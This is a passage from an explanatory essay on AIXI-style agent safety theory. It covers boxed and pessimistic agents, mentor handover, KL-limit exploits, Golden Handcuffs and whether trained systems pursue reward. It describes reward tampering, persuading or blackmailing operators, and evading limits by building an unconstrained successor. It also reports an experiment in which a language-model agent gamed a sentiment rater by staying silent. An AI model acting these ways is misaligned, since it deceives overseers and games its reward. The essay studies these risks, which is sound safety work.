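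The theorem also does not protect the operator, who is inside the room. BoMAI gains from any text, true or false, that persuades the operator to type a high reward. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking BoMAI, in a later episode, for the best argument against its earlier proposal. They also consider blackmail, and reply that the operator can defeat any threat of damage outside the room by doing nothing after leaving, which assumes the operator stays calm. A benign model guarantees only that BoMAI has no motive to cause damage outside, so an operator could still leave with a convincing but faulty bridge design and build it.

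### Planning for the worst plausible world

BoMAI is safe only as long as it stays in its room. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that needs neither a room nor episodes. At each step, the agent selects world models in order of their current probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

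Suppose the agent has three models with probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. An untried shortcut is worth 0.9 in the first two models and 0 in the third, while the usual route is worth 0.6 in all three. With $\beta=0.95$, the agent keeps the first two models and takes the shortcut. With $\beta=0.99$, it keeps all three, so the shortcut's worst case is 0 and the agent takes the usual route.

An agent this cautious would explore very little, so a mentor sometimes acts in its place. The agent hands over control when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every available policy has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the chance of handing over control goes to zero.

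Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has not happened yet and that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. The designers do not have to know how to describe $E$. The theorem gives

$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes }E\text{ for the first time})\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment $\mu$. The proof uses a twin of $\mu$ that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. The constant $c_E$ is the twin's prior weight divided by that of $\mu$. Because no observation before $E$ can distinguish the two, a high enough $\beta$ keeps the twin among the agent's models, so causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore either finds something better to do or calls the mentor.

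This guarantee can require extreme pessimism. Suppose specifying the twin takes 50 more bits than specifying $\mu$, and $\mu$ itself has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. To keep the probability of failure below 1 percent, $1-\beta$ must be below about $10^{-318}$. Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent could first watch the mentor for a long time and use what it learns as its new prior. If that raises the weight of $\mu$ to 0.1, $1-\beta$ can be as large as about $10^{-18}$.

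Even so, this weakens their case that the agent would be useful. They argue informally that a 99 percent pessimistic agent should outperform people, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99 percent certain. But with $\beta=0.99$ and a 50-bit event, the formula gives no guarantee. An agent pessimistic enough for the guarantee to hold can use only patterns it considers far more certain than 99 percent, and it is much less clear how often people miss those.

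Another example from Cohen and Hutter shows a gap in the protection itself, which is that the agent can help bring about an event that the mentor then causes. A mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. Let $E$ be the event that an observer becomes 99 percent sure that the choices are biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, $E$ would probably never happen. When the agent also makes choices, $E$ happens with probability 1, but a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it. The mentor usually makes the toss that causes $E$, after the agent has brought the count close to the observer's threshold. This event is harmless, but an agent could also stack crates higher and higher and leave the mentor to add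 the one that brings them down.

Pessimism may also discourage reward tampering. A pessimistic agent that still considers both the camera hypothesis and the box hypothesis assigns tampering no more value than it would have under the box hypothesis, which should be very little. AIXI, by contrast, would have a reason to test the two hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as motivation and say it does not settle the matter.

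### Why staying close to an imitation can fail

Another way to restrain a reward maximiser is to keep its behaviour close to that of a trusted person. Developers of language models use a version of this. They measure the distance between the agent's policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\rho$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_{a}\pi(a)\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

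The sum runs over whole sequences of actions $a$. The divergence is the average amount of evidence, in bits, that an observer would gain that the agent is acting and not the base policy. If the agent is certain to follow a plan that the base policy follows with probability 1/1024, the divergence is 10 bits. If the base policy would never follow the plan, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit rules the plan out.

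In practice the base policy is only an imitation of the trusted person. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which predicts the person's actions using the same kind of universal prior as AIXI. Suppose the person would never open a certain valve, the imitator opens it one time in a million, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

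Their main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this. For every hypothesis about how the person behaves, the imitator also considers a variant in which the person behaves the same way until some event $E$ first happens, and then follows a plan that earns nearly the highest possible reward. The variant's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, which covers descriptions of $E$, the reward rule and a target value, plus a constant for a search procedure. Each hypothesis and its variant make the same predictions before $E$, so data from that period can't lower the variant's relative weight. When $E$ happens, the imitator therefore gives the high-reward plan a probability of about $2^{-\Delta}$ or more, and an agent that follows the plan diverges from the imitator by at most about $\Delta$ bits.

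If $\Delta$ is 100, a budget of 100 bits for the agent's whole life is enough. Even a limit of 0.001 bits per step adds up to 1,000 bits over a million steps. The agent could leave this budget unused until something simple and unprecedented happens, and then behave in a way that the person never would. The theorem shows only that the limit permits this. Whether this is dangerous depends on what the high-reward plan does.

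More data about the person helps a little, because simple events gradually get used up. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to the trouble self-driving car developers have with new road conditions, even after collecting enormous amounts of data.

Limiting the total variation distance, another common measure of how much two policies differ, is worse. Even if the base policy imitates the person perfectly, the only actions that become more probable are those that maximise expected reward, which the limit was meant to discourage.

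Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real system. A language model, Mixtral, played a student, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. The agent's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded to an automatic rater, and an empty reply counted as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5. The agent's total divergence from the original Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (about 14 or 29 bits). With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing either. The first few silences used much of the allowed divergence, but continuing the pattern after that added almost none. With the 10-nat limit, the agent moved toward the same behavior with moderate success.

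A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within its limit when measured against the model but went well over it when measured against the people the model imitates. Another language model, asked to compare transcripts, preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour within a small budget. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the best plans for getting reward are generally simple, which the theorem also relies on.

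They propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses gives it. Suppose one hypothesis gives a probability of 0.3 to opening the valve and 0.7 to waiting, and another gives 0 to opening it and 1 to waiting. The imitator then opens the valve with probability 0, waits with probability 0.7, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the true description of the person is among the leading hypotheses, this imitator never makes an action more probable than the person does. Any limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on its divergence from the person. But the agent sometimes has to ask for help instead of acting, and nobody yet has a practical way to approximate such an imitator.

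### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, return to a plain reward maximiser but widen the range of rewards it considers possible. The real environment still gives rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes environments with rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designer picks. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little more to gain but believes it could lose a lot.

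Suppose the agent earns 0.7 per step and considers a new scheme that would bring 1 per step. If it gives probability $q$ to the scheme bringing $-L$ forever, the scheme is worth $1-q(L+1)$, and the agent tries it only if

$$q<\frac{0.3}{L+1}$$

With $L=1{,}000$, a risk of 1 in 3,000 is enough to deter the agent. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior freezes an agent by giving heavy weight to one hypothesis about hell. Golden Handcuffs makes hell worse without changing the weights, so even hypotheses with very little weight can deter the agent.

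At each step, the agent calculates the highest value it can expect under its own beliefs. If this is $-1$ or less, meaning every option looks bad, a mentor chooses the action for that step. Separately, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, a randomly chosen mentor takes control for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps in a row, which lets the agent learn from strategies it would not have tried. Otherwise, the agent takes the action it thinks best.

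These random handovers become rare only slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, by the millionth step each handover lasts about 230 steps and the agent acts for roughly 100 steps between handovers, so mentors are still in control about 70 percent of the time. Their share falls to about 26 percent by step $10^9$ and 4 percent by step $10^{12}$.

Theorem 1, the performance guarantee, limits how far the agent's value can fall short of the best mentor's, provided that mentor has a reasonable chance of selection. The number of steps among the first $T$ at which the shortfall exceeds a small fixed amount grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the fraction of such steps approaches zero as $T$ grows. Cohen and Hutter proved only that their 2020 agent eventually catches up with a single mentor, and they gave no rate.

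### Measuring how new a moment is

The safety guarantee needs a measure of novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen use stopping complexity, an idea from other researchers' work in 2017 and 2018. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning, one symbol at a time, and halts exactly at that moment. The first time the temperature passes 100 degrees is very novel, because a short program can halt there. An uneventful moment in the middle of a routine may have no description shorter than its position in the sequence.

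A related quantity, the stopping probability, adds up all the programs $p$ that halt at the end of a history $x$:

$$M_{\text{stop}}(x)=\sum_{p\text{ halts at the end of }x}2^{-|p|}$$

Longer programs get less weight, where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. Along any single history, these probabilities add up to less than 1, so fewer than a thousand moments can have a probability of 1/1000 or more.

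Theorem 5 connects novelty to the handover. AIXI's class of environments includes programs that behave normally until some stopping program halts and then give $-L$ forever. Nothing in the past counts against such a program if its stopping program halts only now. The agent therefore gives permanent disaster a probability of at least $2^{-i}M_{\text{stop}}$, where $i$ is the length in bits of a fixed piece of code that combines the two programs. Its best attainable value is then at most

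$$1-(L+1)\,2^{-i}M_{\text{stop}}$$

This is $-1$ or less whenever $M_{\text{stop}}$ is at least $2^{i+1}/(L+1)$, and then a mentor acts. The same calculation applies just after an action, so the agent never picks an action that would make the history that novel.

Corollary 6 turns this into a statement about events. Let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that decides whether an event $E$ has just occurred. If the agent itself, and not a mentor, takes an action that makes $E$ occur for the $n$th time, then

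$$n\log_2^2(n+1)>L\cdot2^{-K(E)-C}$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the reference machine. For $n=1$ the left side is 1, so if $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor has. With $L$ a thousand times larger than that, the agent also leaves later occurrences to the mentors, up to the 36th.

This guarantee is stronger than the 2020 one because it holds on every history, not just with high probability, and does not depend on how much prior weight the true environment has. It also covers reward tampering, provided that a short program can recognise some necessary step in the tampering, such as the robot touching the camera, and that no mentor ever takes that step.

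### What the protection costs

To rule out a forbidden event of 50 bits, a designer needs $L$ to be at least $2^{50+C}$. Fifty bits is about six characters of text, which is very short for a test of whether a catastrophe has happened. But the test only has to detect the simplest new event that the catastrophe requires. If a robot has to cross a painted line before it can hurt anyone, a short test for crossing the line is enough, as long as the mentors never cross it.

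A larger $L$ makes the agent call for help more often. Theorem 3 gives an upper limit on the expected number of steps, over the agent's whole life, at which the safety rule calls a mentor:

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

The theorem assumes that the true environment never gives a negative reward. Take $L=2^{50}$, which would be enough for a 50-bit event only if $C$ were zero, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$ on the true environment. The limit is then

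$$\frac{1.126\times10^{15}}{0.01}\times693\approx8\times10^{19}\text{ steps}$$

A machine that took a billion steps a second would need about 2,500 years to take that many.

The limit on safety handovers is finite, so if the agent runs forever, their share of its steps approaches zero. The limit depends on the prior weight only through its logarithm, so doubling the length of the true environment's program doubles the limit. The actual number of handovers could be far smaller than the limit, and the theorem doesn't specify when they happen. For a machine that runs for $10^{15}$ steps, the theorem doesn't rule out a mentor making every decision.

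Corollary 6 also implies a lower limit, because being at a particular step is an event. Step 1,000, for example, has never happened before, and a short program can recognise it by counting. So if $L$ is large enough to guard against a 50-bit event, the agent also has to leave the early steps to mentors. Suppose the program that recognises a step takes 10 bits, not including the number to count up to. The agent then cannot act until it reaches a step $t$ at which $t\log_2^2(t+1)$ exceeds $2^{50-10}$. This takes about 1.2 billion steps, or 38 years at one step a second. The constant $C$ cancels out of this calculation but raises the upper limit.

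| Length of the forbidden event | Smallest sufficient $L$ | Opening steps that mentors must take | Upper limit on expected safety handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | $2^{20+C}$ | 37 | $7\times10^{10}\times2^{C}$ |
| 30 bits | $2^{30+C}$ | 6,500 | $7\times10^{13}\times2^{C}$ |
| 50 bits | $2^{50+C}$ | 1.2 billion | $8\times10^{19}\times2^{C}$ |
| 100 bits | $2^{100+C}$ | $2\times10^{23}$ | $9\times10^{34}\times2^{C}$ |

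The performance guarantee is also weak. Theorem 1 limits the sum of the squared shortfalls over the first $T$ steps. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the theorem is informative only once its limit is below $T$. With a single mentor and the same numbers as before, this takes about $4\times10^{100}$ steps. The agent may well match its mentor much sooner, but nobody has proved that it does.

A small $L$ gives an agent that soon works by itself but is protected only against events with very short descriptions, while a large $L$ gives one that mostly passes its work to people. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will have to show whether some value in between suits real tasks.

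### Limits that remain at any setting

The agent cannot distinguish harmful novelty from harmless novelty. If curing a disease would be a simple event that no mentor has brought about, a large enough $L$ prevents the agent from being the first to do it. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if somebody can verify that they are safe. The agent can still outdo its mentors at familiar tasks, where better results do not amount to a simple new event.

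The mentors must also never cause the forbidden event themselves. This is harder than it sounds, because each mentor takes over whatever situation the agent or another mentor has left behind. A careful driver who is handed the wheel halfway round a bend at twice the usual speed may crash, even though they would never have entered the bend that fast. The mentor who makes the decisive coin toss in the 2020 example is in the same position.

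The agent might also build a successor that lacks its constraints. The agent would still hand over to the mentor when its own expected value fell too low, but the mentor might be unable to stop the successor. Corollary 6 would prevent this if a short program could recognise the launch of a successor and no mentor had ever launched anything like one. But if the agent's ordinary work includes writing and running programs, the launch might look like a routine action.

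Like AIXI, the agent is uncomputable. Cohen and Hutter's method of considering only events that a program can recognise quickly would allow a computable version, but that version would still be very slow, and its guarantee would cover only those events.

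## From an uncomputable agent to systems that run

Both the dangerous and the safe agents in these theorems have unlimited computing power. A real machine has to choose its next action in finite time, so a theorem about AIXI is relevant to it only if part of the result still holds without unlimited computing power. Hutter made a first attempt to remove this requirement in the work that introduced AIXI.

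### AIXItl

AIXItl is named for two limits, a time $t$ per step and a program length $l$. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter proposed running every program within both limits at every step and using the best output. The hard part is deciding which output is best, because no program can compute how much reward a plan will earn under the universal prior.

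Hutter's later *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) gets round this by having each program $p$ output a number $w$ along with its action. The number is a claim about the reward that $p$ will collect from now on. Programs could exaggerate, so AIXItl admits only those with a proof that, in every possible history,

$$w^{p}_k\;\le\;V^{p}_{\xi}$$

The claim at step $k$ must never exceed the program's true expected reward under the universal mixture. Before its first action, AIXItl generates every string of $l_P$ bits, checks which ones are valid proofs that a program meets this condition, and keeps those programs. At each step it runs all of them, stops any that exceed the time limit, and takes the action of the program with the highest claim. Hutter proves that, judged by these justified claims, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof.

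The number of operations per step is proportional to $2^{l}\,t$. With a length $l$ of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, and a time limit $t$ of a million operations, one step needs about $1.3\times10^{36}$ operations. This would take a machine that performs a billion billion operations a second 40 billion years. Checking the proofs takes even more computation, since a proof is normally much longer than the program it is about. Hutter calls the factor $2^{l}$ "unreasonably large".

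AIXItl still pursues only reward, so the argument that AIXI would seize its reward also applies to AIXItl whenever an admitted program can justify a high claim for doing so. But AIXItl may choose a mediocre program over one that acts much better if the mediocre program can justify a higher claim about its future reward.

### Small games

A version that ran on an ordinary workstation came about a decade later. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) replaced both the learning and the planning in AIXI's formula with methods that need much less computation.

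For learning, the agent uses only environments that are prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of the history from the bits just before it. One such tree might predict a 1 with probability 0.9 after a 0, and look one bit further back after a 1. There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits, and the number roughly squares with each additional bit. A method called context tree weighting nevertheless computes the prediction of the whole mixture, which gives smaller trees more weight, in time proportional to the depth. The agent therefore learns in the same way as AIXI but lacks nearly all of AIXI's hypotheses.

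AIXI plans by taking alternating sums and maxima over every possible future. In a grid game with four actions, two possible percepts and 12 steps of look-ahead, there are $8^{12}$ futures, or about 69 billion. The approximation samples a few hundred or a few thousand of them. It uses the learned model to simulate one future at a time, records the average result of each action in a tree, and concentrates later simulations on the promising branches.

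In one test game, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10. Listening gives −1 and reports the tiger's position correctly 85 percent of the time. Opening the door that seems safer gives an average reward of −6.5 after one report, but about +6.7 after two reports that agree. A good player therefore has to listen more than once before opening a door, and the agent learned to do this without anyone giving it the rules. The table lists what it needed for near-optimal play in four of the games.

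| Game | Steps of look-ahead while learning | Steps of experience | Simulations per move | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 seconds |
| Tiger | 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 2 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent never sees the whole maze. At each step it receives 16 bits about nearby walls, ghosts in direct line of sight, and the smell or sight of food. Nobody knows the best policy for this game, and Veness and colleagues included it to see how the method scales.

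These games offer almost no evidence about harm. The agent has between two and nine actions, and none of them affects the program that issues its reward. It also has very little capacity to represent tampering. In Pac-Man, each step of history takes 26 bits and the trees look back 96 bits, so the model covers less than four steps of the past. The agent plans only four steps ahead. Cohen and Hutter's camera argument assumes an agent that can represent where its reward comes from and that stands to gain over a long future. If somebody added a button that set the reward to its maximum, the agent would probably learn to press it, but in the same way it learns to eat pellets.

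Fifteen years later, Kim and Lee tested a successor called AIQI on some of the same games: Kuhn poker, a grid and biased rock-paper-scissors. AIQI predicts the return that will follow each action, rather than simulating the future, and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from some random exploration. With context trees as its predictor, it did better than the Monte Carlo agent in all three games for the same computing time. The older agent can still reach optimal play with far more computation.

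### Neural networks and the universal prior

*From AGI to ASI* concedes that Hutter's theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. If AIXI is relevant to today's systems, it is probably because large neural networks approximate the universal prior, though no one designed them to.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) begins by explaining why any successful learner needs a built-in preference. Suppose an unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range, and a learner has seen it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these data, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. Most people would guess that the function leaves every number unchanged, but the formula $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, taken as a remainder after division by 19, fits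 just as well and turns 0 into 9. Earlier success with such guesses doesn't justify this one, because the same count applies to a series of learning problems. Neural networks do far better than chance on new data, so they must favour some functions over others. It remains to be shown that they favour the ones with short programs.

Counting parameter settings gives one reason to expect this. Suppose a network computes a certain function whenever $k$ of its parameters are correct to 8 bits each, whatever the others are. A random setting then computes that function with probability at least $2^{-8k}$, or $2^{-80}$ for ten parameters and $2^{-160}$ for twenty. The universal prior has the same form. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, an informal dialogue, sketches a similar argument for networks trained by gradient descent, "with a lot of hand waving". The simple count leaves out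 the fact that spare parameters usually affect the output, so a network needs further settings to switch them off.

Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and others that, in wide networks, functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large share of the parameter settings. Someone who picked settings at random until one fitted the data would therefore tend to find one of these simpler functions, and experiments have found that networks chosen by random search generalise well. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether this preference for simpler functions extends to all short programs, and what it implies for the methods developers use to train networks.

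Jordi Grau-Moya and others took a more direct approach, training a network only on the output of randomly generated programs with a time limit. The predictor with the lowest average loss on such data is the weighted mixture of those programs, so a network that learned the task perfectly would reproduce a time-limited version of the universal prior. This shows how one could build such a predictor on purpose, but it is weaker evidence about a network trained on internet text, which comes from a very different sample of programs.

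A small network also differs from a short program, because a short program can run for a long time. A few lines of code will compute the millionth digit of π, but a network with a fixed number of layers has to produce its next output in that many stages. Writing out intermediate reasoning gives a language model more stages, though still a limited number. If networks favour functions that are both simple and quick, Christiano's argument about AIXI's prior would carry over to them less well, because its simulated civilisations come from short programs that run far too long for any network to imitate. The argument about the camera hypothesis would carry over better, since a system that already models cameras needs hardly any extra computing for it.

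*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) is part of a growing body of theory relating program length to the size of a network's parameters. Arthur Jacot has a similar result, but Ebtekar and colleagues comment that it is not yet clear whether practical training minimises the quantity it uses. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison, and *Wait, you mean many people don’t already see things this way?* notes that researchers are still proposing other explanations of why networks generalise. The evidence makes some preference for simplicity likely, but it does not come close to showing that this preference is the universal prior.

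### From prediction to action

Even a perfect copy of the universal prior would only be a predictor. AIXI also needs a reward to maximise and a way to compare futures, and a language model trained only to predict text has neither built in.

In *From AGI to ASI*, the next step in AIXI's recipe would be to add explicit search and planning to the predictor. The paper leaves open how closely today's agent software follows this recipe, and how far reinforcement learning teaches a model to plan implicitly. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, developers mostly use the predictor as a starting point for a policy and then reinforce whatever worked in the past, without using its predictions to look ahead.

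The lack of explicit planning may matter less than it seems, since AIQI works without any. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also points out that language models predict actions and percepts together, as the paper's agents do. In this respect joint AIXI, with its learning problems, may resemble current systems more closely than AIXI does.

### Which results carry over

Exact optimality carries over least well to systems that run. *From AGI to ASI* notes that a large network may beat AIXI on any particular set of benchmarks, and that AIXI is certain to win only as the set broadens towards every computable task. A near-optimal average over all computable environments also doesn't show how a machine behaves in our world. If a program for our world takes 1,000 bits, its weight in the average is about $10^{-301}$, so a machine could match AIXI's score to 300 decimal places and do anything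 at all in our world. Comparing the machine with AIXI after both have had the same experience reduces this problem, because the environments consistent with that experience then have much more weight.

Guarantees in the limit of infinite time are not much better. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen distance of the best attainable value, provided its hypotheses include the truth about its own future returns. The proof relies on random exploration to try out every plan. In their grid game, AIQI has four actions and explores 1 percent of the time, so it takes any given action with probability at least 1/400. For a plan of 12 steps, the proof multiplies the predictor's error by $400^{12}$, about $1.7\times10^{31}$. The error converges to zero, but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes.

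Some results do give a limit, but it contains a constant that nobody knows. Veness and colleagues reproduce the standard bound on how badly AIXI's mixture $\xi$ can predict a computable environment $\mu$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{e_k}\Big(\mu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)-\xi(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)\Big)^2\right]\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln2$$

The left side adds up the expected squared errors over the agent's whole life. If the environment's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most 693, so the expected squared error can exceed 0.01 on no more than 69,300 steps. If the program is a billion bits long, the limit is about 69 billion steps. No one can compute the length of the shortest program for the real world, and it changes with the reference machine. The bound covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes.

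Impossibility results carry over much better because they apply to every machine anyone could build. For any computable predictor, for example, there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step, since a program can run a copy of the predictor and always output the bit to which the predictor assigns a lower probability. So no network of any size is universal in the sense that Solomonoff's method is. An adversary with a copy of the predictor could produce such a sequence, although ordinary surroundings don't.

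A worked failure is useful in a different way, because it gives a mechanism and a finite list of conditions that one can check a particular machine against. Kim and Lee construct one for AIQI. In a version with two moves per round, pressing button 1 twice earns a reward of 1, pressing button 1 and then another button earns nothing, and starting with any other button earns 0.3. Suppose AIQI takes over from a policy that, after starting with button 1, pressed it again only 15 percent of the time. AIQI then estimates that starting with button 1 is worth 0.15, so it starts with another button and gets 0.3, although it could get 1 by pressing button 1 twice. Any real system that judges actions by their results under another policy can make this mistake. The delusion box and the camera are also worked failures. None of these examples establishes how often a machine will meet its conditions, which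 takes separate evidence.

### The case for using AIXI, and the trouble with constants

*From AGI to ASI*, which a Google DeepMind team including Hutter and Legg published in June 2026, defends AIXI as a guide to superintelligence. By superintelligence it means, roughly, a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Such a system may be very different from today's, so extrapolating from current systems may not predict it well. AIXI instead provides an upper limit on what any agent could achieve, and the paper expects this limit to become more relevant as AI systems grow more powerful. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which also doesn't immediately provide a recipe for a combustion engine. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows what the theory leaves out. Thermodynamics limits how efficient any engine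 can be but doesn't determine where the driver goes, and an upper limit on capability likewise doesn't determine whom a system would harm.

AIXI Labs, a safety organisation announced in July 2026, relies on a stronger claim, that agents which keep learning and plan over long periods converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. The group says this claim needs more rigorous support, and it is unsure how closely such agents would approach AIXI or by what path. It wants to prove what variants of AIXI will do, including cautious ones that defer to mentors, and then transfer the safer designs to agents built on language models. Cole Wyeth, one of its researchers, provisionally takes a more modest position, that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence. This is easier to defend because it doesn't require real agents to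 converge to anything. The stronger claim also depends on what developers choose to build. They now mostly train agents on separate episodes, which makes it easier to judge whether a reward was deserved, and they may have good reasons to continue.

The most serious objection is that the constants in these theorems, and the shortcuts that real machines take, may matter more than anything the theory describes. Ebtekar, who works at AIXI Labs, and the co-authors of the 2026 paper accept that the constants become large when one compares Solomonoff's method with a specialised predictor that uses background knowledge. They respond by giving the universal predictor access to the same knowledge. Let $q$ be everything already available to the learner, such as the contents of the web, and let $M^{q}$ be the universal predictor that can look things up in $q$. For any rival predictor with code $p$ and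 any data $x$, they prove that

$$L(M^{q},x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\;MI^{q}(p:x)+c$$

Here $L$ is a predictor's total loss in bits, $\mu_p$ is the rival, and $c$ depends only on the reference computer. $MI^{q}(p:x)$ is the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and $q$ lacks, so a rival can beat the universal predictor by a wide margin only if its code already contains such information.

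This deals neatly with the constant, but $M^{q}$ is still uncomputable, and the theorem doesn't show that any network comes close to it. Even a network that did could fail badly. Suppose its total loss over a lifetime were only 1,000 bits above that of $M^{q}$. Each time the network gives the true outcome a probability of one in a million and $M^{q}$ gives it a probability near 1, the gap grows by about 20 bits. The network could make 50 such errors, all of them when deciding whether to interfere with its reward.

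*From AGI to ASI* observes that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. Progress has come from better built-in assumptions, rules of thumb and learned estimates of how good a position is. These shortcuts don't appear in AIXI's equation, but they may largely determine what a machine does in an unfamiliar situation. A machine might never consider the camera hypothesis because its shortcuts don't lead there, or it might consider it early because its training text discusses reward tampering at length.

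This objection applies most strongly to forecasts based on limits and bounds, and much less to failures that somebody can reproduce on a real machine. For example, Cohen and colleagues' theorem about imitation concerned an uncomputable imitator, but it prompted the experiment in which a language model playing a teacher learned to stay silent.

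## Whether trained systems pursue reward as AIXI does

A machine with ample computing power and a nearly universal prior could still differ from AIXI in what it pursues. AIXI maximises reward because its equation contains nothing else to maximise. In a trained system, reward is a number that the training software uses to adjust the network's weights. The trained network might aim at reward, at the task, or at nothing in particular, and the camera argument applies directly only if it aims at reward.

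Many developers train systems with policy-gradient methods. The simplest of these changes the weights $\theta$ after each attempt as follows:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha R\,\nabla_{\theta}\log\pi_{\theta}(a\mid h)$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and the last factor is the direction that makes the chosen action $a$ more probable after the history $h$. For example, a robot with a single weight might start with a 50 percent chance of picking up a piece of litter. With $\alpha=1$, if it picks up the litter and gets a reward of 1, the chance rises to 62 percent, and after another success to 71 percent. A reward of 0 leaves the chance unchanged.

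Suppose the robot can also press its own reward key, but the probability that it does so in any one attempt is one in a billion. In a million attempts, there is only about one chance in a thousand that it presses the key, and until it does, no reward for pressing can affect an update. AIXI can consider pressing the key without having done so, because it can predict the result from its model of the world. Once developers stop updating the robot's weights, reward no longer affects its behavior, and it continues to pick up litter without being rewarded.

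### Turner's case against expecting reward seekers

Alex Turner, who co-wrote the power-seeking theorems, based an objection on this difference in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He doesn't expect training to make reward a system's main goal.

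In his example, a person presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the AI to do so, such as recognising trash and grabbing it. Later the AI works out that pressing the button itself would make it more inclined to press it again, but nothing in its training has made that a reason to press. If it has come to care about tidying, it has a reason not to press, because pressing would turn it into a system that no longer tidies.

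Turner rejects the usual counterargument that training must produce reward seekers because it selects whatever gets the most reward, arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people mostly want other things. Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with a reward-maximising policy, but Turner points out that their conditions fail in the real world, where an AI that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

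Turner writes that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever", unless its reward is something like a constant. "Always" is too strong, since AIXI with a dogmatic prior may never move. But his main point is that this has no practical relevance, because he knows of no real training method whose limit is AIXI.

Turner has since found a weakness in his own argument, which assumed that a system acquires other motives before it can think about reward. A language model is trained on text about reward, graders and cheating AIs before reinforcement learning begins, so that later training can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. For this and other reasons, he now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously. A system would prove him wrong if it chose reward over the task more than 70 percent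 of the time across varied tasks, without being told or shown to do so, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

The 2022 essay is also about policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a learned model. A machine that searched its model for the plan with the highest predicted reward would pursue reward by construction, as AIXI does.

### Why broad training might produce one anyway

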